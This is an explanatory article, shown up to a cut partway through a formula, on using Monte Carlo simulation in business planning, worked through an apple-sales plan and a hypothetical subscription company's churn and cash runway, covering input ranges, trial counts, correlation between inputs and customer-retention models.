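# Monte Carlo simulation in business scenario tools: how it works and how to explain its results without overstating certainty

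## What simulation adds to a single-number forecast

Monte Carlo simulation is a way to forecast with a model whose inputs are uncertain. The model can be an ordinary spreadsheet plan. A computer runs it thousands of times, each time with a new random value for every uncertain input, and the forecaster studies the spread of the results. Companies use the method to estimate how long their cash will last, how many customers they will lose, or how a price change might affect revenue.

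### A plan with one guess per input

*Risk Analysis in Investment Appraisal* (Savvides, 1994) gives a simple example. A firm expects to sell 100 units at $12 each. Each unit requires $3 of materials and $4 of wages, and other expenses total $200. Receipts of $1,200 minus costs of $900 leave a net cash flow of $300.

Every input here is a best guess. Savvides points out that an analyst who uses only best guesses treats them as certain, and so presents the result as certain too. Suppose the price turns out to be $10 and more expensive apples raise the materials cost to $4. The firm then takes in $1,000 and spends $1,000, so it makes no profit instead of the forecast $300. A reader who sees only the $300 cannot tell how likely this outcome is.

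To find out, someone has to write down what else might happen. Savvides identifies price, volume and material cost as the inputs that are both uncertain and important. The values below are invented for illustration. The three values in each row are equally likely, and the inputs are independent, so a low price does not make high sales more likely, though in a real market it probably would.

| Input | Worse than planned | As planned | Better than planned |
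|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $12 | $13 |
| Units sold | 80 | 100 | 110 |
| Materials per unit | $4.00 | $3.00 | $2.50 |

Each row is a *distribution*, a description of which values a quantity may take and how likely each is. A distribution for an uncertain input is called an *input range*. Most tools let the user enter the lowest, most likely and highest values, then fill in the distribution between them.

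A *trial* is one run of the model with one randomly drawn value for each uncertain input. One trial might draw a price of $10, sales of 110 units and materials at $3, which gives a net cash flow of $130. This plan has only 27 possible combinations, with results from a loss of $40 to a gain of $515. A long simulation would produce each combination about equally often.

A *percentile* is the value below which a stated percentage of results fall. In the apple plan, the 10th percentile is roughly $20 and the 90th is roughly $450, since there are only 27 results. The range between them is the *80% interval*, which is meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. The forecast therefore changes from "$300" to "probably between $20 and $450".

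The *model probability* of an event is the share of trials in which it happens. *The ChanceOmeter* (Sam Savage, ORMS Today, 2026) describes calculating it for an investment portfolio by dividing the number of trials with a return above 8% by the total number of trials. In the apple plan, 11 of the 27 combinations reach $300 or more, a model probability of 41%. The firm would miss its plan more often than not, because each bad surprise in the table is twice the size of the good one. The 41% equals the real chance only if the model and the input ranges are right, and the ranges in this example are made up.

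The gap can be much wider in practice. McKinsey's *Making better decisions* (2014) describes an oil company whose managers had a 5% chance of matching their base-case projections. They had the same chance of covering the project's capital needs before its fourth year, and on average would not do so until the sixth.

### Average inputs do not always give the average result

In the apple plan, the average price ($11.67), average sales (96.67 units) and average material cost ($3.17) give $235, which is exactly the average of the 27 results. A forecast built from average inputs is right on average here because the plan only adds and multiplies independent inputs. This stops being true when a formula divides by an uncertain input, or when the result depends on a cap or a threshold.

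A subscription company may not know its *churn*, the share of customers who cancel in a month. With constant churn, the average customer lifetime in months is 1 divided by churn. If churn is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, the lifetime is either 50 months or about 17, for an average of about 33. But the average churn is 4%, which gives a lifetime of 25 months. A planner who uses the average churn understates the average lifetime by a quarter, because a fall from 4% to 2% adds 25 months, while a rise from 4% to 6% removes only about 8.

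The average value of a nonlinear function with uncertain inputs is not its value at the average inputs, as Savage (2026) explains in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*. Mathematicians call this Jensen's inequality. The average result is higher than the single-number answer for customer lifetime, but lower for a shop that orders a fixed quantity of stock, an example from *Flaw of Averages Trilogy*. Weak demand reduces the shop's sales, but strong demand cannot raise them above the quantity ordered, so average profit is less than the profit at average demand. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives price changes, economies of scale and capacity that grows in steps as other common reasons why business models are not linear.

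Averages can also mislead about deadlines and penalties. In Savage's ORMS Today article, a software release needs four final tests, which run in parallel and take six weeks each on average. If each test has an independent 50% chance of finishing within six weeks, the chance that all four do is 1 in 16, or about 6%. In Savage's experience, most people put it at about 50%. ORMS Today's *Using Stochastic Data Systems* (2026) describes a $1 million penalty that applies only when an outcome crosses a threshold. The average outcome doesn't cross it, so the penalty at the average is $0. But 15% of outcomes do, so the average penalty is $150,000.

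Savage has a commercial interest here because he founded ChancePlan.AI, which sells tools of this kind, as *The Internet Economy Meets the Chance Economy* (2025) explains. But anyone can check the examples by redoing the arithmetic, without having to trust him.

### What best, base and worst cases leave out

Many planners deal with uncertainty by adding a best and a worst case. For the apple plan, these would be a gain of $515 and a loss of $40, compared with a gain of $300 in the base case. Savvides considers this better than sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time, because a scenario can change several inputs together. He still calls both methods "static and rather arbitrary".

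Engelhard and Anderson (1983), in *A Method of Assessing Risk in Forestry Investments*, a research paper for the US Forest Service, note that high and low estimates give a possible range but don't show which result is most likely. The best and worst cases of the apple plan each come up once in 27 combinations, but a manager who sees three numbers side by side could easily assume they are equally likely.

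Suppose a planner builds a worst case by setting each of three inputs at the edge of its worst 10% of outcomes. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three turn out at least that badly is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If they always go wrong together, it is 1 in 10. The tendency of uncertain inputs to move together is called *dependence*, and here it makes the same worst case 100 times as likely. A board might reasonably hold cash against a 1-in-10 event but not a 1-in-1,000 event, so it needs to know which kind of event the worst case is.

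Adding up cautious figures also ties up more money than a company needs to meet its own standard. In the second ORMS Today article, two departments each expect to spend $1 million but ask for $1.17 million, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. Their combined budget has an 88% chance of being enough, because they are unlikely to both overspend in the same year. The excess over what an 80% chance requires grows with the number of departments.

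Cases are still useful for discussing a particular event, such as the loss of the largest customer, but they don't show how likely an outcome is.

### From solitaire to investment decisions

The apple plan doesn't need random numbers because anyone can list its 27 combinations. A plan with ten uncertain inputs and ten possible values for each has ten billion combinations, so the practical approach is to sample some of them at random. The Monte Carlo method began with a problem of this kind.

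The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled playing solitaire in 1946 while recovering from an illness and trying to calculate the chance of winning a game. After much effort, he wondered whether it would be more practical to lay out the cards a hundred times and count the wins (quoted in Eckhardt, 1987).

Metropolis (1987) recounts in *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* that statisticians already knew about this kind of sampling but had largely given it up because the calculations were so long and tedious. The first electronic computer, the ENIAC, removed that obstacle. In March 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann sent a colleague at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, a detailed plan for applying it to neutrons in fissionable material. The computer would follow one neutron at a time, using random numbers to decide where it collided and what happened next, and repeat this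 until the results gave a reliable statistical picture. Metropolis, a physicist at the laboratory, suggested the name as a reference to Ulam's uncle, who borrowed money from relatives because he "just had to go to Monte Carlo".

David Hertz, a consultant at McKinsey, brought the method to business. In his 1964 *Harvard Business Review* article "Risk Analysis in Capital Investment", he argued for using probability distributions in investment decisions. The article has more than a thousand citations, according to a biography from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research.

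Engelhard and Anderson describe Hertz's procedure. The analyst identifies the inputs that determine the return on an investment and gives each one a distribution. The computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the return, and repeats this several thousand times. It then ranks the returns so the analyst can see the chance of earning at least a given return.

One argument for simulation is based on a short calculation. Suppose six factors determine an outcome, and the estimate for each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all six are right is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. By this reasoning, a conventional forecast would predict the actual outcome less than 5% of the time. This somewhat overstates the problem, because errors can cancel, and a forecast with two wrong inputs may still be close to the actual outcome. The calculation also treats the six factors as independent. Still,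 it shows how little of the confidence in each estimate carries over to the whole set.

Engelhard and Anderson's main example is a pine plantation harvested after 30 years, which they simulated 10,000 times. A conventional calculation using the most likely values gave a return of about 5.1% a year. In the simulation, the plantation earned at least that much in 42.7% of trials. It had an even chance of earning 4.9% or more, and two chances in three of earning 4.3% or more. It lost money in 503 trials, mostly because the model assumed that 5% of plantations would be lost to catastrophe or a change of land use. Engelhard and Anderson say that the price distributions were best guesses about a future market, so the resulting probabilities are subjective too.

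Few companies could use Hertz's method at first. Savvides explains that each analysis needed its own program on a large, expensive computer, and that the method spread only once desktop computers became powerful enough. By 2006, a spreadsheet product from Frontline Systems could rerun thousands of trials almost instantly whenever a user changed an input, according to INFORMS (2006).

### The tools on offer in 2026

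Vendors' product pages are a good guide to what a tool offers and make clear how much work it leaves to the user, but they are poor evidence of how accurate its forecasts are.

Spreadsheet add-ins require the most from the user, who must already have a working model in the spreadsheet. Simulate, a free add-on for Google Sheets, is typical. According to its Google Workspace listing, the user selects the input cells, gives each a range and one of three distributions (triangular, normal or uniform), and selects the formula cells to watch. Each run produces up to 1,000 trials. The add-on is a public test version, and its developers list correlations among the features they may add later. By default, it therefore treats inputs as independent, even if they are related in the actual business.

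@RISK, a commercial add-in for Excel, needs the same kinds of input but offers far more choice. Lumivero's *Monte Carlo Simulation Software* advertises runs of 10,000 trials or more and over 40 distributions, though another Lumivero page gives the number of distributions as over 90. The software can also fit a distribution to historical data the user supplies. ChanceCalc+, which *Excel Tools* describes as a test version, can read ready-made libraries of trials. The user then only has to enter a target to get the chance of reaching it, but someone else has chosen the ranges. A price comparison by Analytica, a competitor, lists @RISK at $2,900 a year and ChanceCalc+ at a one-time price of $1,500.

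An add-in is convenient but not required for simulation. Teaching material from MIT OpenCourseWare uses a plain spreadsheet, with the random numbers and formulas for one period in a single long row. Copying the row down simulates later periods.

Planning software keeps a company's budget and forecasts in one product. *Forecasting with (un)certainty*, from the planning software maker Causal, argues that most models neglect uncertainty and that people go wrong by estimating from averages. Whether a simulation runs in planning software or a spreadsheet, someone still has to choose the formulas, a range for each uncertain assumption, and the result to watch.

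AI-driven tools reduce the typing. Sourcetable, which makes an AI spreadsheet, invites users to tell a chatbot in ordinary language what simulation they want. For the release-date app in the ORMS Today article, Savage gave ChatGPT a library of trials for the four test durations, an image for a button and a plain description of the problem, and ChatGPT wrote the working app. When a user gives only a description, the AI model also chooses the ranges.

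Some products described as simulation work differently. Principle, according to Tech.eu's *Principle wants companies to stop predicting the future — and start simulating it* (2026), tests hundreds of possible outcomes, from competitors' moves to geopolitical shocks. Simile and Aaru use AI models to simulate customers. According to *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), a report on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, Simile builds its simulated people from in-depth interviews, and Aaru from public and licensed data. A client can test a product or change a price or policy, then observe how the simulated population reacts. If 30% of the simulated customers cancel after a price rise, that 30% is a prediction of behavior, not a model probability in the sense above, because nobody has drawn uncertain inputs from stated ranges and counted trials. Huxiu reports that Aaru reproduced a complex survey for the consultancy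 EY in one day, with results close to the original. It also reports that Aaru got the 2024 US election wrong and that the field has no common standard for measuring accuracy.

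## Simulating churn and cash step by step

### The company and its equations

A hypothetical subscription company starts the year with 1,000 customers and $600,000 in cash. Each customer pays $100 a month, and the company signs up 40 new customers a month. It spends $150,000 a month, which is more than it takes in, and its managers want to know whether the cash will last the year.

Two equations describe the company:

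customers this month = customers last month × (1 − churn) + 40

cash this month = cash last month + $100 × customers this month − $150,000

With 3% churn, 970 of the original customers stay through the first month and 40 new ones join, so 1,010 customers pay $101,000. Costs exceed receipts by $49,000, which is the company's *net burn*, the cash it loses in a month. After repeating the calculation for 12 months, the company has about $70,000 in cash left. Other churn rates lead to very different results.

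| Monthly churn | Customers at year end | Year-end cash | Cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,215 | $145,000 | in month 19 |
| 3% | 1,102 | $70,000 | in month 14 |
| 4% | 1,000 | $0 | at the end of month 12 |
| 5% | 908 | −$65,000 | in month 11 |
| 6% | 825 | −$126,000 | in month 11 |

A negative figure is the amount the company would have to raise to get through the year. The last column gives the company's *runway*, the time until cash runs out. The dividing line is 4% because 4% of 1,000 is 40, so at that rate the company loses as many customers as it gains. It then burns $50,000 every month and runs out of cash at the end of the year.

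Net burn stays above zero all year in every row, so cash only falls. A company with money left in month 12 therefore cannot have run out earlier, and checking the final balance is enough. A business with seasonal sales or annual prepayments would have to check its lowest balance of the year instead.

Savvides describes the first stage of a simulation as building a model that would predict correctly if it had the correct inputs. The model here leaves out taxes and late payments, and it assumes that costs stay the same however many customers the business serves. If one of these simplifications matters, it affects every trial.

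### The trial loop

Suppose the company's managers use its records and their own judgment to estimate churn at 3% most likely, 2% at the lowest and 6% at the highest. A common way to model three such estimates is with a *triangular distribution*, in which the probability rises in a straight line from zero at 2% to a peak at 3%, then falls in a straight line to zero at 6%. Clark, Reed and Stephan (2010) use this distribution to simulate investment projects, with the same worst, most likely and best cases that a scenario analysis would use.

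The simulation then runs as follows:

1. Draw one churn rate from the triangular distribution.
2. Start with 1,000 customers and $600,000, and apply the two equations 12 times with that churn rate.
3. Record the year-end cash.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop after the chosen number of trials.

To make the draw in step 1, the computer generates a random number U between 0 and 1 and treats it as a percentile. A quarter of the triangle's area lies below 3%, so there are two formulas, both giving churn in percent:

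churn = 2 + 2√U, if U is below 0.25

churn = 6 − √(12 × (1 − U)), otherwise

If U is 0.10, churn is 2.63% and the company ends the year with $97,000. If U is 0.50, churn is 3.55% and $31,000 is left. If U is 0.80, churn is 4.45% and the company is $30,000 short.

After many trials, the 80% interval for year-end cash runs from about −$59,000 to $97,000, with a middle value of $31,000. The model probability of running out is the share of trials with churn above 4%. In this simple case the geometry of the triangle gives the exact answer:

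(6 − 4)² / ((6 − 2) × (6 − 3)) = 4/12 = 1/3

In the single-number plan, with churn at 3%, the company gets through the year with $70,000 to spare, but it runs out of cash in one trial out of three. Three trials in four end with less cash than the plan because the triangular distribution for churn extends up to 6% but only down to 2%. Its average is (2 + 3 + 6) / 3, or 3.67%.

A question with an exact answer is a useful test of a new spreadsheet, even though it doesn't need a simulation. If the result after 10,000 trials is 25% or 40%, the spreadsheet contains a mistake.

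Journal of Accountancy's *Expect the unexpected* (2017) shows how to build the loop in ordinary Excel, with one row for each trial. In its example, a company's bank requires operating profit of at least 1.5 times interest. Revenue and variable costs are uncertain, with averages of $10 million and 35% of revenue. Each row draws a random value for each and calculates the ratio. The finance chief copies the row 100,000 times and finds that the ratio is below 1.5 in 2.18% of the rows. Excel redraws every random number whenever the sheet changes, so the article suggests pasting the finished results elsewhere as fixed values.

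The subscription company's simulation needs more columns because each trial covers 12 months. Another option is to build the 12-month model once and rerun it with Excel's Data Table command, which can run 10,000 trials per keystroke, according to INFORMS (2016).

### How many trials are enough

Running the simulation again with new random numbers changes the answer slightly, but the change can be large when there are few trials. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Using a Probabilistic Model to Investigate Financial Risks* gives the example of a toll road. Investors put in $20 million of their own money and borrow $80 million. Annual revenue is equally likely to fall anywhere from $20 million to $25 million, and operating costs anywhere from $10 million to $15 million. The spreadsheet has only 20 rows, one for each trial. Over ten runs, the average return on the investors' money ranged from 16.8% to 23.2%.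 The true average is 18%, because $22.5 million of revenue (the midpoint), less $12.5 million of costs (also the midpoint) and $6.4 million of interest, leaves $3.6 million on the $20 million invested.

For a probability, the typical error from a limited number of trials has a simple formula. If the true model probability is p and there are N trials, the standard error is

√(p × (1 − p) / N)

About two runs in three land within one standard error of p, and about 95% land within two. For the company's 1/3 chance of running out, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 trials and 0.5 with 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many trials. Savvides wrote in 1994 that 200 to 500 trials should be enough, which here would give a standard error of 2 to 3 points.

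The Journal of Accountancy example shows this variation. It first gives the chance of breaking the bank's condition as 2.18% and later as 2.28%. The standard error at 100,000 trials is about 0.05 percentage points, so two separate runs could differ by 0.1 points through chance alone.

Vose Software's *How many Monte Carlo samples are enough?* recommends choosing the precision first and then solving the formula for N, the number of trials. To estimate the company's figure of about 1/3 to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, an analyst needs about 8,500 trials. Rare events need more trials for the same relative precision. If an event has a 1% chance, 1,000 trials will contain about ten cases, and the standard error will be almost a third of the estimate.

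*Latin hypercube sampling* gives more precise results from the same number of trials. According to SigmaXL's *Input Distribution Sampling*, the method divides each input range into as many equally likely slices as there are trials. It draws one value from each slice, so the draws cannot bunch together by accident. In a test by Lumina, a software vendor, the average of 100 draws from a bell-shaped distribution had a typical error of 0.005 with this method and 0.100 with ordinary draws. Ten Six calls the method's benefits "very minor" in explaining why a scheduling tool doesn't offer it.

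Both can be right, because the gain depends on the model. With churn as the only uncertain input, 1,000 slices would give the company's 1/3 almost exactly. With many inputs, the method spreads the samples of each input evenly but still combines them at random, so the gain is often smaller. Since 10,000 ordinary trials of a small model take seconds, few business users need to worry about the choice.

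More trials can't correct a wrong input range. The chance of running out of cash would be 17% if the highest churn were 5% instead of 6%, and 45% if it were 7%. Changing the highest churn by one percentage point therefore affects the result far more than the half-point error left after 10,000 trials. More trials also can't account for costs or relationships between inputs that the model omits.

Strong, Steiger and Wilson (2009), in *Introduction to Financial Risk Assessment Using Monte Carlo Simulation*, warn that the conclusions of any quantitative study depend heavily on its inputs. They ask analysts to check the model's assumptions and to test how the results change when the inputs do. Running a million trials to get a figure like "33.4%" is not a substitute for either check.

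### Redrawing churn every month

The trial loop draws churn once and uses it for the whole year. Many people building such a spreadsheet would instead draw a new value for each month, which looks more realistic because churn does vary from month to month. Doing so lowers the simulated chance that the company runs out of cash from 33% to about 12%.

Average year-end cash hardly changes, at about $24,500 with one draw a year and $22,800 with twelve. But its *standard deviation*, a measure of spread, falls from about $60,000 to about $19,000. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of results lie within one standard deviation of the average. The company runs out of cash only if churn is high for much of the year. A single draw exceeds 4% a third of the time, but twelve separate draws rarely average more than 4%, because bad months and good months cancel out.

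Vose Software's *Common spreadsheet mistakes in risk modeling* warns that addition and multiplication often behave differently when the numbers are uncertain. Multiplying a fixed monthly result by 12 gives the same total as adding it 12 times. But if the monthly result is random, multiplying one draw by 12 keeps all of its uncertainty, while adding 12 separate draws cancels much of it.

The right choice depends on what the managers don't know. Here the range of 2% to 6% describes their uncertainty about this year's churn rate. If churn is 5% in January because a competitor has a better product, it will probably be close to 5% in February too. Redrawing the rate each month assumes that February's churn is unrelated to January's.

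The toll-road spreadsheet shows how easily the two ideas become confused. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, the spreadsheet's 20 rows could be 20 successive years or 20 possible results for a single year. Either reading works for a question about one year, but they give very different answers for the average return over 20 years. If each year is drawn independently, the standard deviation of that average is about 2 percentage points. If the uncertainty is about the road's lasting level of traffic and costs, it is about 10 points, because a disappointing first year would be followed by 19 similar years.

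Real churn often falls between these two extremes. *Correlation* measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no linear relationship) to +1 (exactly together). If the correlation between one month's churn and the next is 0.5, and is weaker between months further apart, the company's chance of running out of cash is about 22%. At 0.9 it is about 32%, almost the same as with a single draw. Both figures are based on a bell-shaped distribution of year-end cash.

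*Valuation of Projects with Stochastic Cash Flows and Intertemporal Correlations* (2014) likewise finds that correlation has a negligible effect on a project's expected value. It also finds that analysts can estimate the spread well by assuming independence when correlation is moderate or low. The second finding doesn't hold for the subscription company, where a month-to-month correlation of 0.5 already makes the spread 60% wider than it would be if months were independent.

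A practical solution is to draw the year's underlying churn rate once per trial, then add a small separate variation each month. Looking at a few individual trials also helps. According to PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, every trial should be a case an expert would accept as possible. A trial in which churn jumps from 2.4% to 5.5% and then falls to 2.8% in three months would fail that test at most companies.

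### Luck in who cancels

So far, 3% churn has removed exactly 30 customers out of 1,000. In reality each customer either stays or leaves, so the number would vary even if everyone had exactly a 3% chance of canceling. At the average churn rate of 3.67%, the company should expect about 37 cancellations in the first month, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.0367 × 0.9633) ≈ 6

An unlucky early month costs more than an unlucky late one, because the company misses those customers' payments for the rest of the year. Over 12 months, this kind of luck gives year-end cash a standard deviation of about $13,000. Not knowing the churn rate contributes about $60,000. The squares of independent standard deviations add, so the total is √(60² + 13²) thousand dollars, or about $61,000, which is only slightly more than it would be without luck.

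Leaving out uncertainty about the churn rate changes the result completely. Suppose a tool fixes churn at 3% and simulates each customer's decision separately. Each trial looks very detailed, with more than 12,000 random draws, one per customer per month. But the estimated chance of running out of cash is practically zero, because luck alone would have to cost the company $70,000, which is more than five standard deviations.

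Luck matters more when there are fewer customers. A company that has 100 customers paying $1,000 each and gains four new ones a month has the same expected revenue. Its standard deviation from luck is about $41,000, because each cancellation costs ten times as much. A business that depends on a few large contracts should simulate each one separately.

### When churn and new sales move together

The number of new customers is uncertain too. Suppose each trial draws one monthly figure and uses it all year, from a distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 9. One extra customer a month brings in about $6,800 over the year, since those who join in January can pay up to 12 times and those who join in December pay once. A standard deviation of 9 customers therefore adds about $62,000 of uncertainty to year-end cash, roughly as much as churn does.

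The combined effect depends on whether the two inputs are related. A weak product or a recession could cause more customers to leave and fewer to join. Churn and new customers would then be negatively correlated, and both would tend to hurt the company in the same trial. A promotion could create a positive correlation by attracting many customers who soon leave.

If a and b are the standard deviations that the two inputs give to cash, and r is the correlation between their effects on cash, the combined standard deviation is

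√(a² + b² + 2 × r × a × b)

The sign needs care. High churn and weak sales both reduce cash, so a correlation of −0.5 between the inputs means r = +0.5 between their effects. Taking a as $59,000 and b as $62,000, and treating year-end cash as bell-shaped around $23,000, gives these results:

| Correlation between churn and new customers | Standard deviation of cash | 5th percentile of cash | Chance of running out | Chance if the company starts with $700,000 |
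|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | $60,000 | −$76,000 | 35% | 2% |
| 0 | $85,000 | −$117,000 | 39% | 7% |
| −0.5 | $104,000 | −$149,000 | 41% | 12% |

Moving from independence to a correlation of −0.5 raises the chance of running out of cash only slightly, from 39% to 41%, but it lowers the 5th percentile by $32,000. If the managers want to raise enough money to be 95% safe, they would underestimate their needs by that amount if they ignored the correlation. With $100,000 more in the bank at the start, the same change in correlation raises the chance of running out from 7% to 12%.

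The difference comes from where the threshold lies. Correlation widens the distribution but barely moves its middle, and for this company zero is close to the middle. Henke (2021), in *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, makes the same point about cost estimates, where a wrong correlation causes larger errors in results further from the 50% level. An analyst who checks only the average or the median could easily conclude that dependence doesn't matter.

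The simplest way to build in a relationship is to calculate one input partly from the other. For a correlation of −0.5, the spreadsheet could use

new customers = 40 − 5.3 × (churn − 3.67) + random variation

with churn in percent and a standard deviation of 7.8 for the random variation. New customers still average 40 with a standard deviation of 9, but each extra point of churn now lowers the expected number by 5.3.

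Savvides uses a similar equation for the apple business, with a correlation of −0.8 between price and sales volume, to avoid grossly inconsistent trials such as a very high price with very high sales. A reasonable guess at the correlation is enough for this purpose. Savvides also advises simulating only the few inputs that matter most, partly because every added input makes inconsistent combinations more likely.

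Many tools use a method that Iman and Conover published in 1982. It changes the order of the random draws without changing their values. For 1,000 trials of the company, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 churn rates and, separately, 1,000 numbers of new customers.
2. Create two unrelated columns of 1,000 scores, z₁ and z₂, from a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
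3. Replace the second column with −0.5 × z₁ + 0.866 × z₂. The number 0.866 is √(1 − 0.5²), which keeps the standard deviation at 1. The new column has a correlation of about −0.5 with the first.
4. Rearrange the churn rates to follow the ranking of the first column, and the new-customer numbers to follow the ranking of the second.

The trial with the highest score in the first column receives the highest churn rate, and so on down the list. Both inputs keep the values drawn in step 1, so their ranges don't change. Henke explains that for more than two inputs, the method replaces step 3 with matrix algebra, and the user must supply correlations that can all hold at once. For example, two inputs that both closely follow a third cannot move in opposite directions.

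The match is approximate with few trials. In Henke's smallest example, with only four values per input, the target was −0.22 and the result was −0.18. The gap shrinks when analysts run many more trials, as they normally do.

Other tools, including the one SigmaXL describes, use a *copula*, a formula that specifies how the percentiles of several inputs are related. The most familiar kind starts with correlated scores like those in step 3 and converts each score into a percentile. For example, a trial might have a churn score of 1, which is the 84th percentile and gives churn of 4.6%, and a new-customer score of −0.5, which is the 31st percentile and gives about 35 new customers. Some copulas can also make inputs move together more strongly in extreme conditions than in normal ones, which a single correlation can't represent.

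All of these methods need someone to choose the correlation. According to PetroWiki, the model builder is responsible for assigning it and justifying it from historical data or experience. A tool that doesn't require a correlation will usually treat the inputs as independent, which understates this company's risk by $32,000.

### When customers differ

The model also gives every customer the same churn rate. Suppose instead that half of a group of customers have a 1% chance of canceling each month and the other half a 9% chance. The average is 5%, but a forecast based on 5% goes wrong:

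customers left after a year at a uniform 5% = 0.95¹² = 54%

customers left with the two groups = ½ × 0.99¹² + ½ × 0.91¹² = 60%

After two years the gap is wider, at 29% versus 44%. The customers most likely to leave go first, so loyal customers make up a growing share of those who remain. The group's overall churn falls from 5% in the first month to 3.3% in the twelfth, although no individual customer has become more loyal.

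The invented company ends the year $65,000 short of cash if all customers churn at 5%. It ends only $30,000 short if half of its existing customers and half of its new ones churn at 1% and the rest at 9%.

The error can also go the other way. A company that gains 20 customers of each kind every month eventually settles at 2,000 loyal customers and about 220 who are likely to leave, with overall churn of only 1.8%. A planner who applies that 1.8% to new customers will badly overestimate how long they stay, because their churn starts at 5%. The distinction matters most when a company is about to spend heavily on attracting new customers.

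Theta Equity's *How to undervalue your business by 50% in one easy step* gives an example from Vodafone's Italian business. In 2003, Vodafone reported annual churn of 6% for 70% of its customers, 35% for another 20% and 65% for the last 10%. The average churn is 17.7%, which implies a customer lifetime of 5.6 years. Calculating each group's lifetime and averaging the results gives about 12.4 years. The longer estimate assumes that the loyal group keeps its 6% rate for decades, which nobody can know.

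A company rarely knows which customers belong to which group, or how many groups there are. Fader and Hardie (2007), in *How to Project Customer Retention*, offer a model that needs only the number of customers who remain after each period. They imagine that every customer tosses a coin at each renewal and cancels if it lands on heads. Each customer's coin keeps the same chance of heads forever, but the coins differ from one customer to another. A flexible curve called the beta distribution describes how they differ, using two numbers, α and β. The share of remaining customers who renew at the t-th opportunity is then

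retention = (β + t − 1) / (α + β + t − 1)

Multiplying the retention rates together gives the share of the original customers who remain. The retention rate in the formula rises with t, so retention improves as the group ages.

Fader and Hardie tested the model on two groups of subscribers with annual contracts, followed for 12 years. They estimated α and β from the first seven years and forecast the remaining five. For the Regular group, α was 0.704 and β was 1.182. These values give a retention rate of 63% at the first renewal and 94.5% at the twelfth, very close to the actual rates. The forecasts of how many customers would remain after 12 years were too high by 2% for the Regular group and 4% for the High End group. A straight line fitted to the same seven years of High End data gave a forecast 81% too low, and a curve that had matched those years almost perfectly gave one 92% too high.

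The model is easy to set up in a spreadsheet. Fader and Hardie (2014), in *A Spreadsheet-Literate Non-Statistician's Guide to the Beta-Geometric Model*, estimate α and β with Excel's Solver from only four renewals of the Regular group. They predicted that 160 of the original 1,000 customers would remain in year 13, and 173 did. Programmers can use the version in PyMC-Marketing, an open-source library.

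The formula can't reproduce the High End group's retention, which dipped at the second renewal before rising. Fader, Hardie and colleagues (2018), in *"How to Project Customer Retention" Revisited*, repeated the test with only four renewals, and the model forecast far too few remaining customers. With their estimates, the formula projects that about 31% of customers remain after 12 years, compared with the actual 39%.

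They therefore extended the model so that each customer's chance of canceling can change over time. This significantly improved the fit for the High End group but made almost no difference for the Regular group. In the High End group, individual customers became more likely to cancel the longer they stayed, even as the group's retention improved. This contradicts the common belief that rising retention shows growing loyalty, though the evidence comes from two groups at one unnamed company. For forecasting, the paper concludes that differences among customers matter more than changes within each customer.

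The same effect can distort the value of a whole business. *Customer-Base Valuation in a Contractual Setting* (Fader and Hardie, 2010) gives the example of a firm that gains 10,000 customers a year, a third of whom have a 90% chance of renewing and the rest a 50% chance. Applying the overall retention rate of 69% to everyone values the current customers at $4.9 million. Accounting for the differences between customers gives $7.9 million, so the simple method understates their value by 38%.

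To use such a model in the trial loop, the spreadsheet must track each month's new customers as a separate group, with a retention rate that depends on how long they have been customers. The values of α and β are also estimates, often based on only a few renewals. Keeping them fixed would repeat the mistake of fixing churn at 3%, so each trial should draw its own pair.

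## Setting the input ranges from records and judgement

### One entry can decide the result

The subscription company's records support the managers' lowest and most likely churn rates, 2% and 3%. But the result depends heavily on the highest rate, 6%, which is their guess for a year worse than any they have seen.

| Highest churn entered | Average churn in the simulation | Chance of running out of cash |
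|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 17% |
| 6% | 3.7% | 33% |
| 8% | 4.3% | 53% |

A manager who wants the plan approved could halve the simulated risk by entering 5% instead of 6%, and nobody could show beforehand that 5% was wrong. The same problem arises when a consultant or an AI model supplies the number.

Clark and colleagues describe a medical group considering an MRI scanner. Daily scans were expected to grow by 20% a year, with 15% as the worst case, and the simulation gave a 72.3% chance that the project would earn more than its required return. To show how much an optimistic sponsor can gain from a single input, they lowered the worst case to 5% and kept everything else the same. The chance fell to 47.8%.

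### What the records can settle

Suppose 30 of the company's 1,000 customers canceled last month. Because of luck in who cancels, the underlying rate could be somewhat higher or lower than the observed 3%. The standard error formula used earlier for trials also works for customers:

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) = 0.54 percentage points

Six such months give 6,000 monthly customer observations and reduce the standard error to 0.22 percentage points. In a bell-shaped distribution, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors to each side, so the range here is 2.7% to 3.3%.

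The formula assumes that the underlying rate stayed the same for all six months, which can be checked quickly by looking at how much the monthly counts vary. At a constant rate of 3%, monthly cancellations should have a standard deviation of about 5.4. If the six counts were 18, 25, 41, 22, 44 and 30, they would still average 30, but their standard deviation would be 10.5. Chance alone would rarely produce that much variation, so the rate itself was probably changing.

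A month without cancellations is not a reason for a small company to enter 0% as the most likely monthly cancellation rate. If 100 customers each have a 3% chance of canceling in a month, there is about a 5% chance that none of them does.

### Why next year needs a wider range

If the company used 2.7% to 3.3% as its 80% interval for next year, the simulation would almost never show it running out of cash, because the 4% threshold is more than four standard errors away. But the interval describes only the churn rate of the past six months. Next year the company may change its product, a competitor may cut prices, or a recession may lead customers to cancel. Using five years of the same kind of records would make the mistake worse, because the standard error would fall to 0.07 points although next year would be no easier to predict.

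The differences between past years are a better guide. Suppose average monthly churn was 2.1%, 3.5%, 2.6%, 3.9% and 2.9% in the last five years. The average is 3.0% and the standard deviation, s, is 0.71 points, of which luck explains very little. For n past years, an 80% interval for the next one is

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

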